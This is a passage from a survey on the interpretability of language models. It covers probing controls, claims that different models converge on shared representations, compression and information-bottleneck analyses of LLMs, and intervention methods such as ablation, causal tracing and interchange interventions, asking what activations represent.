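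### A current study: activations from written reasoning

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies two open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. When either model writes out its reasoning before answering, it computes activations at every step. Copying one of these activations into a run without written reasoning sometimes recovers the answer. The paper uses a separate probe for each task and layer to predict from the activation whether copying it will recover the answer.

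A probe could do well by learning only where in the reasoning an activation came from, because activations from earlier positions succeed more often. The study therefore adapts Hewitt and Liang's idea into two controls. The first gives all activations from the same position the same random label, so a probe can learn the labels only by identifying the position. The second shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks any link between an individual activation and its result.

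The study scores each probe by the probability that it ranks a random successful activation above a random failed one, so guessing scores 0.5. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen. If the control probes scored at least 0.5, the real ones averaged at least 0.78 for LLaMA and 0.76 for Qwen. The activations therefore contain decodable information about their own usefulness that their position doesn't explain.

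This label is closer to the signalling account than a part-of-speech label is, because it describes how the rest of the model uses an activation. But the effect comes from the copying experiment, and the probe only predicts it. The shuffled control also tests less than Hewitt and Liang's random tags, since shuffling leaves no rule that carries over to new examples. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), which uses small models trained on strings of brackets, probes trained on the real labels scored 100% and probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 24%, no better than guessing from position. Such a low score shows that the test did not leak the answers, but the probe may still have been complex enough to memorise.

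### Whether models converge on the same representations

Researchers can also compare two models without choosing any labels, by checking whether both treat the same inputs as similar. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's theory that the things we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

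Their test used 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. A vision model processed the images and a language model the captions. For each item $i$, they found the $k = 10$ items with the most similar activations in each model and counted how many appeared on both lists. If $N^A_k(i)$ and $N^B_k(i)$ are the two lists and $n$ is the number of items, the average overlap is

$$s = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|N^A_k(i) \cap N^B_k(i)\big|.$$

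More capable language models overlapped more with vision models. Other measures compare the similarities between all items instead of only the nearest ones. The best known is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which works roughly like a correlation between two tables of similarities.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger models can score higher by chance. Activations with more dimensions give a higher CKA even if they are unrelated, unless the number of items grows too. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models allow more comparisons, so their best match tends to be higher by chance. For neighbour overlap on a single pair of layers, the chance level is $k/(n-1)$, or about 1%, whatever the size of the model.

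To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, and repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. Doing this many times gave them a range of chance scores. They set a threshold $\tau$ that chance exceeds no more than 5% of the time and rescaled the real score $s$ to

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right),$$

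where $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible score.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. The researchers therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge only on local neighbourhoods. They found the same pattern when they compared language models with video models.

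The loss of the CKA trend weakens the original evidence less than it may seem, because Huh and colleagues had themselves found only "a very weak trend" with CKA, according to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026). Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove a real trend, because searching for the best layers raises the chance threshold more for some models than for others. When they corrected CKA at a fixed layer instead, either in the middle or at the end, its trend with language-model size kept the same direction. They conclude that convergence of the whole pattern remains an open question.

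The surviving result also shows less similarity between models than "local" suggests. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out that among 1,024 assorted images, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. In a larger collection, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with cars in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with captions about the same make. When they increased the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This was still far above chance, but it meant the models shared fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. The overlap stayed stable when $k$, the number of neighbours compared, grew in proportion to the collection. They conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently. They also found that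 the trend towards greater overlap levels off with recent language models.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports convergence on a larger scale, in the network of shortest links that connects all the items. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models join an item to its nearest neighbour, so most of this agreement is the same neighbour overlap.

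These comparisons are related to probing because, as Baker and colleagues note, the distances between activations determine how well a linear decoder can separate any two groups of inputs. If all these distances were the same in two models, linear decoders could draw the same distinctions in both. Matching neighbours give much less assurance of this. We would also expect neighbours to match if both models merely kept information about the things people mention in captions, since captions describe the images.

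### What the labels contribute to content

A probe's success, if it holds up under suitable controls, shows that the activations differ in a way that a decoder of that kind can detect. On the information-theoretic account, that can be enough for representation. But it does not show whether later layers use the information. To test that, researchers have to remove or change the decoded property and see what happens to the output.

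Decoding also can't determine what a state represents, because the researcher chooses the labels. Suppose a collection of letters in which every letter signed with a woman's name is by a woman and every other letter is by a man. One researcher labels the letters by the gender of the name and another by the gender of the writer. Their labels are identical, so they train the same probe. Then a man signs a letter as Mary, and the probe outputs "woman". The first researcher counts this as correct and concludes that the activation represents the name, while the second counts it as an error in either the probe or the model. Adding such letters to the collection would make these two labels differ, but others would still coincide, such as "a woman's name" and "a name that readers take for a woman's".

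## Compression studies: what models keep and what they discard

A probe tests for one property at a time, and the researcher chooses which. Researchers can use compression to study all of a model's distinctions together, by measuring how many bits the model needs and which differences between texts it discards. Lossless compression stores a text in fewer bits and recovers it exactly, while lossy compression permanently discards some differences. Language models are very good at lossless compression, but it is harder to establish whether their activations perform lossy compression.

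### Prediction as lossless compression

A good predictor makes a good lossless compressor because it can give short codes to likely texts. *Language Models as Zero-shot Lossless Gradient Compressors* (2024) uses an example in which a text contains only the symbols A and B, and a model always gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. Arithmetic coding turns each message into an interval between 0 and 1. If the first symbol is A, the interval shrinks to between 0 and 0.8, and if it is B, to between 0.8 and 1. Each later symbol narrows the current interval in the same proportions.

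The message AAA ends with the interval from 0 to 0.512. The sender needs only enough binary digits to identify a region inside that interval. The digit 0 covers the range from 0 to 0.5, so one digit is enough. BBB ends with the interval from 0.992 to 1 and needs seven digits, 1111111. A receiver who has the same model and knows the message contains three symbols can repeat the divisions and recover the message.

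The width of the final interval is the product of the symbols' probabilities, so the length of the code is roughly

$$\log_2\frac{1}{p_1} + \log_2\frac{1}{p_2} + \dots + \log_2\frac{1}{p_n},$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the model gave to symbol number $k$ after seeing the ones before it. This comes to 0.97 bits for AAA and 6.97 for BBB. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, this sum is the model's cross-entropy on the text. The training loss is the same quantity with natural logarithms, averaged over tokens, so training a model to predict text also trains it to compress text. Bad predictions lengthen the code. If A makes up 80% of a text but the model gives it a probability of only 0.2, the average is 1.92 bits per symbol, nearly twice what the text would take with no model at all.

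Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tested this on a large scale with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They fed the model a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches, recorded speech and random data, 2,048 bytes at a time. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of original size. The four conventional programs at the top received each file whole. The small transformer was trained only on Wikipedia.

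| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 100.0 |
| LZMA2 (general) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 100.0 |
| PNG (images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 100.0 |
| FLAC (audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 107.8 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 |

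The abstract gives Chinchilla even lower figures for images (43.4%) and speech (16.4%). By either set of figures, a model trained mainly on text compressed them better than programs designed for pictures and sound. Researchers had paired neural networks with arithmetic coding since the 1990s, and another group tested a Llama model at about the same time as this study, so what was new was the range of data and the size of the models. The percentages also exclude the size of the model itself. Counting Chinchilla's 140 gigabytes of weights raises the figure for text to about 14,000%. The text result may also partly reflect memorization, because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia.

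The images are a fairer test of general ability, but they also show that compression requires little representation of meaning. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and a model can exploit this without any state that represents what the picture shows. Delétang and colleagues also ran the argument in reverse, using compressors as predictors. If adding a symbol to a file makes the compressed version 3 bits longer, the compressor has in effect given that symbol a probability of 1/8. Gzip predicts text in this sense too, although nobody thinks it understands text. When they used gzip to continue half-finished images, its continuations were noisier than Chinchilla's.

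### Rate and distortion

Lossless compression preserves every comma. An MP3 file, by contrast, drops frequencies that most people cannot hear, and Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, argue that training makes a language model compress text in a similar way. The theory of such trade-offs, rate-distortion theory, goes back to Shannon. Let $X$ be the original and $\tilde X$ the compressed version. The rate is their mutual information, $I(X;\tilde X)$. The distortion $d(x,\tilde x)$ is a number that says how bad it is to put $\tilde x$ in place of $x$. If $D$ is the largest average distortion that the user will accept, the lowest possible rate is

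$$R(D) = \min_{p(\tilde x \mid x)\,:\ \langle d(x,\tilde x)\rangle \le D} I(X;\tilde X),$$

where the angle brackets denote an average and the minimum is over all ways of assigning compressed versions to originals.

Suppose rain and sunshine are equally likely, and a wrong report has a distortion of 1 and a correct one has a distortion of 0. A user who accepts one wrong report in ten needs at least 0.531 bits per report. A code that matches the weather 90% of the time carries exactly that much. Inverting the code leaves the amount of information unchanged but raises the average distortion from 0.1 to 0.9. Mutual information therefore can't show that the inverted code is worse, but the distortion measure can, because whoever wrote the measure had already decided which signal should go with rain.

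The chosen distortion measure is sometimes a poor one. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of an image with every pixel inverted, like a photographic negative. Many natural measures assign it a huge distortion, even though for many purposes no relevant information has been lost. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) raised the same problem for speech in *The information bottleneck method*. A transcript takes far fewer bits than a recording and keeps all the words, but nobody can write down the correct distortion function for sounds. They called an arbitrary choice of this function "an arbitrary feature selection".

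### The information bottleneck

Tishby and colleagues replaced the distortion function with a second variable, $Y$, which the compressed version should help to predict. Their method, the information bottleneck, looks for the compression that minimises

$$I(X;\tilde X) - \beta\, I(\tilde X;Y).$$

The first term is the number of bits that the compressed version keeps about the original, and the second is the number it provides about $Y$. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. When $\beta$ is 0, the best solution is to treat all originals alike. As $\beta$ grows, the best solution keeps finer distinctions between originals, provided they help to predict $Y$.

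Suppose that letters are equally often formal or casual and equally often signed Mary or John, and that style and name are independent. Let $Y$ be the register of the reply, determined by the letter's style alone. A code that keeps both style and name has a rate of 2 bits and provides 1 bit about the reply, so it scores $2-\beta$, where lower is better. A code that keeps only the style scores $1-\beta$, and one that keeps nothing scores 0. For any $\beta$ above 1, the best code keeps the style and drops the name. If $Y$ is instead the writer's gender, and every Mary is a woman and every John a man, the best code for the same letters keeps the name and drops the style.

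Tishby and colleagues presented their method as a way for information theory to deal with "meaningful" information, which Shannon had set aside. The method gives a precise answer once its user has chosen the relevant variable, $Y$, to suit their own purpose. In the paper's example, the relevant variable for a recording is the transcript if the aim is to recognise speech, and the speaker's identity if the aim is to recognise people.

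Language models are a special case because their training already supplies a relevant variable, the text that follows, so researchers do not need to add one afterwards. Developers chose this target, but it shaped the model's weights, whereas a probe's labels did not. This brings the information bottleneck close to the signalling account, which holds that content depends on what training rewarded.

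The bottleneck measures success by mutual information with $Y$, so it rates an inverted code as highly as the original. Rate-distortion theory can distinguish the two, but only if someone first defines what counts as an error, which the bottleneck doesn't require. In *Generative Emergent Communication*, Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025) consider simulated signalling games in which the receiver has to reconstruct what the sender saw. They note that the usual training objective is, up to a constant, a lower bound on the mutual information between observation and signal. A receiver that misreads the code scores below the bound's maximum, however many bits the signal carries.

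### Human categories and model clusters

Shani, LeCun and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, used rate-distortion theory and the information bottleneck to compare language models with people. Their human data came from three psychology studies from the 1970s. The studies cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, and include people's ratings of how typical each item is of its category. People consider an orange a more typical fruit than a squash, for example.

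For each model, Shani and colleagues used k-means to sort the items' vectors into as many groups as there were human categories. K-means is an algorithm that looks for groups whose members lie close to the group's average. They then compared the groups with the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On average, every model did better than chance, but larger models did not do better than smaller ones. With input embeddings, BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters, scored between 0.16 and 0.27 on the three datasets. Llama 3.1, which has 70 billion, scored below 0.04 on each.

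The models captured typicality less well. If they treated typical items as people do, a robin's vector would be closer to the category "bird" than a penguin's. This closeness correlated with the human ratings at 0.12 to 0.16 for the input embeddings of the large Llama model, 0.25 to 0.38 for BERT-large, and 0.35 to 0.44 for Word2Vec, a 2013 method that gives each word a single fixed vector. Text statistics therefore contain more information about typicality than this measure detects in the large models.

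To compare efficiency, Shani and colleagues scored each way of grouping the items by

$$\mathcal L = \Big(\log_2 n - \frac1n\sum_c n_c \log_2 n_c\Big) + \beta\,\frac1n\sum_c n_c\,\sigma_c^2.$$

Here $n$ is the number of items, $n_c$ the number in group $c$, and $\sigma_c^2$ the average squared distance of the group's vectors from their mean. The first part is the rate, which is how many bits an item's group gives about the item. The second is the distortion, and $\beta$ was set to 1. Lower scores are better. The models' groups scored lower than the human categories at most of the numbers of groups tested, and Shani and colleagues conclude that models tend to compress aggressively while people keep richer, less compact concepts.

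An invented example shows how much this depends on the choice of distortion. Suppose a model places four animals on a line, with the robin at 0, the bat at 1, the penguin at 4 and the dog at 5. People who sort them into birds and mammals put the robin with the penguin and the bat with the dog. Each animal is 2 away from the middle of its group, so the distortion, measured as the mean squared distance, is 4. K-means puts the robin with the bat and the penguin with the dog, for a distortion of 0.25. Adding the rate, which is 1 bit for both groupings, gives scores of 5 and 1.25. The second grouping, which separates animals that fly from animals that don't, is more efficient only because the model's distances reflect flight more than ancestry.

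Shani and colleagues' comparison has the same bias. They measured the distortion of the human categories in the models' vectors, and k-means chooses groups to reduce distortion in those same vectors. With equal numbers of groups, the k-means groups were almost certain to do better on the distortion part of the score. Showing that people compress less efficiently would also require scoring both groupings by distances that reflect human judgements of similarity.

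The first version of the paper used only input embeddings, which ignore context. A later version covered more than 40 models and added activations computed in short sentences such as "This is a robin." Context improved agreement with human categories, and this agreement usually peaked in the middle or later layers. But the input embeddings scored better on $\mathcal L$, so by this measure the models' vectors became less efficient as they became more like human concepts.

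The later version also compares encoders with decoders. An encoder such as BERT uses the text on both sides of a word, whereas a decoder, the kind of model behind most chatbots, uses only the text before it. Encoders agreed better with human categories and were also more efficient, with lower scores on $\mathcal L$. To reduce the effect of different training data, Shani and colleagues repeated the comparison with four model families they could match more closely (GPT, Pythia, Cerebras and T5). Encoders kept their advantage, but T5 is the only one of the four with an encoder, so some other feature of T5 might explain the result.

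### The dispute over compression during training

These comparisons concern finished models, but in 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed that a neural network also follows the information bottleneck while it learns. Its layers would first gain information about the correct output, then lose information about the input that doesn't help predict that output. Tishby and Zaslavsky thought this second phase explained why trained networks cope with new inputs. Two years later Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, also one of Shani's co-authors, reported with Tishby that small networks went through both phases.

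Conklin and colleagues recount that two groups questioned in 2019 how general this was. Saxe and colleagues found that the second phase could depend on the nonlinearity, the function that each artificial neuron applies to its total input. Goldfeld and colleagues found that networks could generalise without compressing.

In a network without randomness, the exact mutual information between activations and the input may never fall, so researchers estimate it by sorting activations into bins, and the estimate depends on the bins they choose. Suppose four equally likely inputs give a neuron the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, and each bin is 0.25 wide. Each value falls into its own bin, so the neuron appears to carry 2 bits. Training then increases the neuron's weights. If its nonlinearity levels off at 1, the values might become 0.91, 0.94, 0.97 and 0.99, which all fall into the top bin, and the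 measured information drops to 0. The four values still differ, though, and narrow enough bins would recover both bits. If the nonlinearity had no ceiling, the larger weights would have spread the values out instead.

One defense of the wide bins is that later layers may be unable to use differences as small as 0.02. The claim is then about usable information, meaning what a reader of limited precision could recover. To support it, researchers would have to show that the bins match what later layers can distinguish.

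### Compression in language models

Conklin and colleagues looked for the two phases in OLMo2, a family of open models with published snapshots from training. Ordinary bins require too much memory at this scale, so they instead scaled every activation to the same length and recorded how strongly its direction matched each of a set of random directions. They estimated how much the activations reveal about the current token and the next one from the spread of these matches, averaged over all layers. They used 10,000 text samples from a large collection of web pages.

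In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about the next token rose in the first phase of training. When the training loss began to level off, information about the current token fell while information about the next token held steady, as Tishby and Zaslavsky had predicted. The 32-billion-parameter model behaved similarly. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from efficient compression.

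The fit was worse when Conklin and colleagues took more context into account by using sequences of three or four tokens instead of single tokens. The second phase then also reduced information about the following text, which the bottleneck is supposed to preserve. They suggest this happens because a language model's input and output are both stretches of the same text, so it is difficult to discard information about one without losing information about the other.

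They describe the trained models as close to optimal because the ratio of output information to input information approaches 1. They acknowledge that this limit is looser than the true bottleneck. When the input is a single token, it isn't a strict limit, because the activation also depends on earlier tokens, which may carry more information about the next token than the current one does. The ratio is more useful for comparing models than for judging how close any of them is to optimal. The results are also compatible with the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that activations almost surely determine the prompt. "Forgetting" here means that a coarse measurement no longer separates two activations, which can point in nearly the same direction and still differ enough for an exact method to tell them apart.

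Across 47 open models, the ratio had a correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks. Information about the following token alone had almost no correlation with performance (0.08). The best predictor was how much information the activations contained about which of two replies human raters had preferred, with a correlation of 0.76. Efficient compression of web text predicted results on mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge but not on following instructions, which preference information did predict. Performance therefore seems to depend at least as much on which information a model keeps as on how compactly it keeps it.

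Shani and colleagues found no significant correlation between $\mathcal L$ and performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning (−0.20 across 13 models, $p = 0.51$). This is weak evidence of a disagreement with Conklin and colleagues, since a study of 13 models would probably fail to detect even a correlation of 0.52. The two measures also differ, because models score better on $\mathcal L$ when they group nouns compactly and better on Conklin and colleagues' measure when their states predict the next piece of text.

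### Compression as evidence about meaning

A representation can lose distinctions that people make and still have meaning. Vervet monkeys sometimes give their leopard call for a cheetah, and the call still has content if it makes listeners climb a tree. The word "bird" covers both robins and penguins. If a model's states don't distinguish typical from atypical members of a category, their content may simply be coarser than that of human concepts, or divide things up differently.

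OLMo2's larger models seem to keep what helps predict the following text and lose some of what doesn't. We would expect this if training preserved states for their usefulness, as the signalling account requires. This finding is more relevant than efficient compression, which is not evidence for meaning on its own, since image patches compress well for reasons unrelated to what they show. But Conklin and colleagues averaged over whole models, so their figures do not identify any particular state or the components that respond to it.

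Compression measurements do not make any state inside the model true or false. The training loss works like a distortion measure for the final prediction, which can be badly wrong about the next token, but it does not separately score activations in the middle layers. Whether such an activation is mistaken depends on what later layers do with it, which cannot be determined by counting the bits it retains.

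## Intervention studies: whether the model uses what can be read

To find out what later layers do with an activation, researchers change it and observe the output. If a model uses information that a probe has found, removing that information should make the model worse at tasks that depend on it, and replacing it with different information should change the output to match.

### Three criteria for a representation

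Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform a task, and the activations must be capable of misrepresenting the property. Harding takes these criteria from philosophers of cognitive science and offers them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition.

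To test the criteria, the researcher divides the model at the activation she wants to study. The encoder computes the activation from the text, and the decoder computes the output from the activation. If the cut comes after layer 10, for example, the first ten layers are the encoder and the rest are the decoder. The encoder and decoder correspond to the sender and receiver of a signalling game. In place of payoffs, the researcher chooses a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is.

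Harding's main example is an imaginary error by BERT. Trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, BERT labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. A probe that can tell nouns from verbs in new sentences is enough to meet the information criterion. The other two criteria require interventions.

### Removing, changing and correcting one property

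Harding's "ablate" intervention removes information about one property and leaves other information alone. It works best on inputs that the model handles correctly. Suppose BERT accepts "She waltzes every evening", and a probe gives "waltzes" a probability of 0.9 of being a verb and 0.1 of being a noun. An intervention that brings both to 0.5 raises the probe's uncertainty from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. If $h$ is the activation, $a(h)$ the altered activation, $g$ a probe for part of speech and $g_Y$ a probe for some other property, the intervention must satisfy

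$$H\big(g(a(h))\big) > H\big(g(h)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(g_Y(h)\,\|\,g_Y(a(h))\big) \approx 0.$$

The left-hand condition is that the probe becomes less certain about the part of speech, and the right-hand condition is that predictions about other properties, such as whether the subject is singular, barely change. Harding requires the left-hand condition to hold for every accurate probe that might resemble the way the decoder reads the activation, because an edit could hide the information from one probe and leave it available to the decoder. In practice, researchers can test only some of these probes and a limited list of other properties.

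If BERT then gives a lower probability that the sentence is grammatical, it was using information about the part of speech. But the output has to get worse in the expected way. Harding gives the example of a model that continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If removing information about number changes this to 50% each, the model was using that information to choose the verb. If the model instead continues with "was" 99% of the time, the edit has disturbed something else.

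A "modify" intervention moves the probe's prediction towards a value the researcher chooses. If the researcher changes the prediction for "waltzes" from verb to noun in "She waltzes every evening", BERT should start to reject the sentence. This would show that the decoder responds to the particular value, whereas a failure after removal shows only that it needed some value.

A "correct" intervention changes the activation to represent the true value. For the sentence about John, the researcher moves the activation from "verb" to "noun". If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word. If the probability doesn't rise, the error probably arose elsewhere, or the edit missed the form in which the decoder reads the part of speech.

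This tests for false states, which measurements of information could not do. However, it uses probes trained on the correct labels as a substitute for the decoder. If the encoder inverted its code for nouns and verbs, a retrained probe would adapt to the inversion but the decoder would not. The *correct* intervention would then change nothing, although the decoder misread every word. A *modify* intervention would reveal the mismatch, because moving the probe's prediction towards "noun" would make the decoder treat the word as a verb.

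### Information and use as sources of content

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, finds two similar conditions in many philosophical theories of content. On an information condition, a state represents what it correlates with in the relevant circumstances, such as those of evolution or training. On a use condition, it represents what the processing and behaviour it drives are directed at. Chalmers doubts that Harding's third criterion, the possibility of error, helps determine what a state represents, and regards it as a requirement that any good theory of content must meet.

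While probing relies on the information condition, causal tracing, a method for locating facts inside a model, relies almost entirely on use. In the best-known case, Meng and colleagues gave the model GPT-J the text "The Eiffel Tower is in" and corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", so the model no longer answered "Paris". They then restored the original activations at different layers. As expected, restoring the last layer before the output did the most to recover the answer, but restoring certain activations in a middle layer had the next largest effect. Editing that middle layer made the model place the tower in Rome and advise people who wanted to see it to fly there. But Chalmers notes that the edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit seems to have changed something narrower than a belief about where the tower is.

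Harding's use criterion requires a representation to affect the model's output through the information it carries about the property in question. An edit that changes the answer by damaging the model's grammar would not meet it. Her first two criteria together cover how a signal varies with the world and how the receiver responds to it. The signalling account also requires an explanation of what maintains these two relationships.

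### What happens when researchers remove a property

In 2021 Ravichander and colleagues showed that probes can recover linguistic properties from models trained on tasks that do not require them. In the same year, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes a property from a model's activations and measures the effect on its predictions. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this with new probes until linear probes could no longer recover the property. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. They found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model's predictions depended on the property.

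Harding points out that this method only approximates her ablate intervention. A non-linear probe can still recover the deleted property, so a non-linear decoder might too. Deletion can also affect other properties. Suppose an activation contains two numbers. A part-of-speech probe uses only the first, while a tense probe adds 0.6 times the first to 0.8 times the second. Deleting the first number removes the part of speech but also changes the tense probe's output. Random deletions control for the number of directions removed, but not for the other information in those directions.

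*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applies a finer method to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open 9-billion-parameter model from Google. It starts with a probe that reads "true" or "false" from the model's activations. It also uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large collection. The study ranks the features by how closely they align with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's behaviour is to them. The two rankings overlap by only about 12%, with a rank correlation of 0.10.

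Removing features that ranked highly for their influence on both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The study counted only interventions that left the output coherent. The selection partly explains the 27%, because the shared features had to rank highly for their influence on behaviour. The 6% is more informative because it shows that features can strongly affect the probe's output but have little effect on the model's. Removing the shared features left most outputs unchanged, so the model's answers probably depend on other features as well.

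*Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a similar gap for a property that affects human decisions. People tend to take smaller risks after realising a loss, for instance by selling a share, than after a loss on paper. In layer 18 of a Gemma model, one direction distinguished realised from unrealised outcomes, even in prompts not used to find it. But changing activations along that direction did not reliably change how much risk the model took.

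A failure like this can result from a bad probe. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests probes on Llama-2-7B for a named person's birth year, a property for which earlier research had already found a direction that works. After an intervention, the model continues a sentence of the form "[name] was born in 19", and the study averages the possible decades, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If pushing the activation along a probe's direction does not shift this average, the probe has found the wrong direction. The paper argues that probes trained without a penalty on large weights tend to find such directions. A failed intervention is therefore evidence against only the direction tested, and the model may still use the property in some other form.

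Removal can also change behaviour in the opposite way to what a hypothesis predicts. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a model with 160 million parameters that did worse than chance on a test with repeated names, choosing correctly only 31.7% of the time. A linear direction in its activations encoded whether a name had appeared before. Removing that direction should have raised accuracy if the information was misleading the model, but accuracy fell to 29.0%, a difference of about 8 of the 300 prompts. It fell to 23.0% when the researchers subtracted four times as much, which is more than removal requires. Control directions made little difference. The direction seems to influence the choice, but it is not the source of the error.

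A large drop in accuracy may have little to do with the content of what researchers removed. For example, a computer needs its power supply to add, even though the power supply doesn't represent numbers. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) searched five models for the circuits behind six tasks, including addition and logic. A circuit here is a set of attention heads and of the blocks that process each position separately. For most tasks, disabling the circuit did more harm than disabling a random set of the same size. But disabling another task's circuit was almost as harmful, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points of accuracy for one method of finding circuits and 5.4 for another.

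Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but they varied from one example of a task to the next. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. A researcher can therefore find parts of a model that a task needs without finding a stable signal about the task.

### Activations that no text produces

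Harding warns that an intervention can also push an activation so far from its usual values that the model behaves strangely, and that the effect can grow as it passes through later layers. Suppose one number in an activation is always 4 for nouns and 6 for verbs. Setting it to 0 removes the distinction, but the later layers never received a 0 there during training, so any errors might come from the unfamiliar value rather than the lost distinction. Setting it to the average, 5, is a smaller change, although no word produces a 5 either. Li and Subramani disabled components by setting their output to zero, but they reached the same conclusions when they used averages instead.

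Researchers can avoid invented values by copying an activation from the model's run on another text, which is called an interchange intervention or activation patching. But copying the whole activation also brings in everything else it carries about that text. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof that an activation almost surely identifies its prompt suggests that it could carry a great deal. Copying only one part avoids this problem but may create a combination that no text would produce.

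Harding raises a different objection to copying. A researcher who copies the state for "noun" from another sentence assumes that the model represented the noun correctly there, which is least certain for the kinds of input on which the model makes mistakes. Copying is also a poor test of what would have happened if the model had represented "waltzes" correctly in the original sentence, because the copied state comes from a different sentence.

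Conversely, an intervention may have no effect because the model compensates for it. In a transformer, a later layer can take the same information from another position in the text, so the decoder may still have access to information that was removed from one activation. As a partial remedy, Harding suggests looking at how each later layer's provisional prediction changes, instead of waiting for the final output.

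### Matching a network to any algorithm

Some researchers use interventions to test whether a network carries out a whole algorithm. In one task, the network receives two pairs of objects and should output yes if both pairs match or both differ, and no otherwise. A natural algorithm decides whether the first pair match, does the same for the second pair, and compares the two answers. Suppose the network receives A, A, B, B and outputs yes. The researcher then replaces the part of its activation that supposedly holds the answer for the first pair with the same part from a run on A, C, B, B. If the network follows the algorithm, it should now output no. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

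A trained network rarely keeps the answer for each pair in separate neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map $\phi$, a reversible function that re-expresses the activation as a new set of variables. They swap some of these variables and convert the result back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{the variables } \phi(h) \text{, with some replaced by those of } \phi(h_{\text{other}})\big).$$

Researchers train the map to make the swaps succeed. If the map is a simple rotation, success suggests that the network already stores the variables separately along different directions. A complicated map might itself supply the algorithm.

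Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, if the map can be of unlimited complexity, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are, and no two inputs may produce the same activation at any layer. Every layer must have some activation that leads to each possible output. The network must have enough neurons at each stage to assign some to every step of the algorithm, and it must perform the task correctly. Roughly, the proof works because each activation identifies its input, so such a map can determine what the algorithm would do after a swap and convert the result into an activation that produces the same answer.

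The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". With a non-linear map, the interchange accuracy was almost perfect even for models with random weights, which could not do the task. These models do not meet the theorem's last assumption, so the problem also occurs in cases the proof does not cover. Interchange accuracy alone would therefore imply that a random network contains a working signal for who should receive the mango.

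But when Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, which suggests that it had learned facts about particular names instead of a general procedure. Linear maps also followed the 410-million-parameter model's own progress more closely during training. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think that the model encodes the relevant information linearly. They have no general rule for other cases, where a researcher must weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

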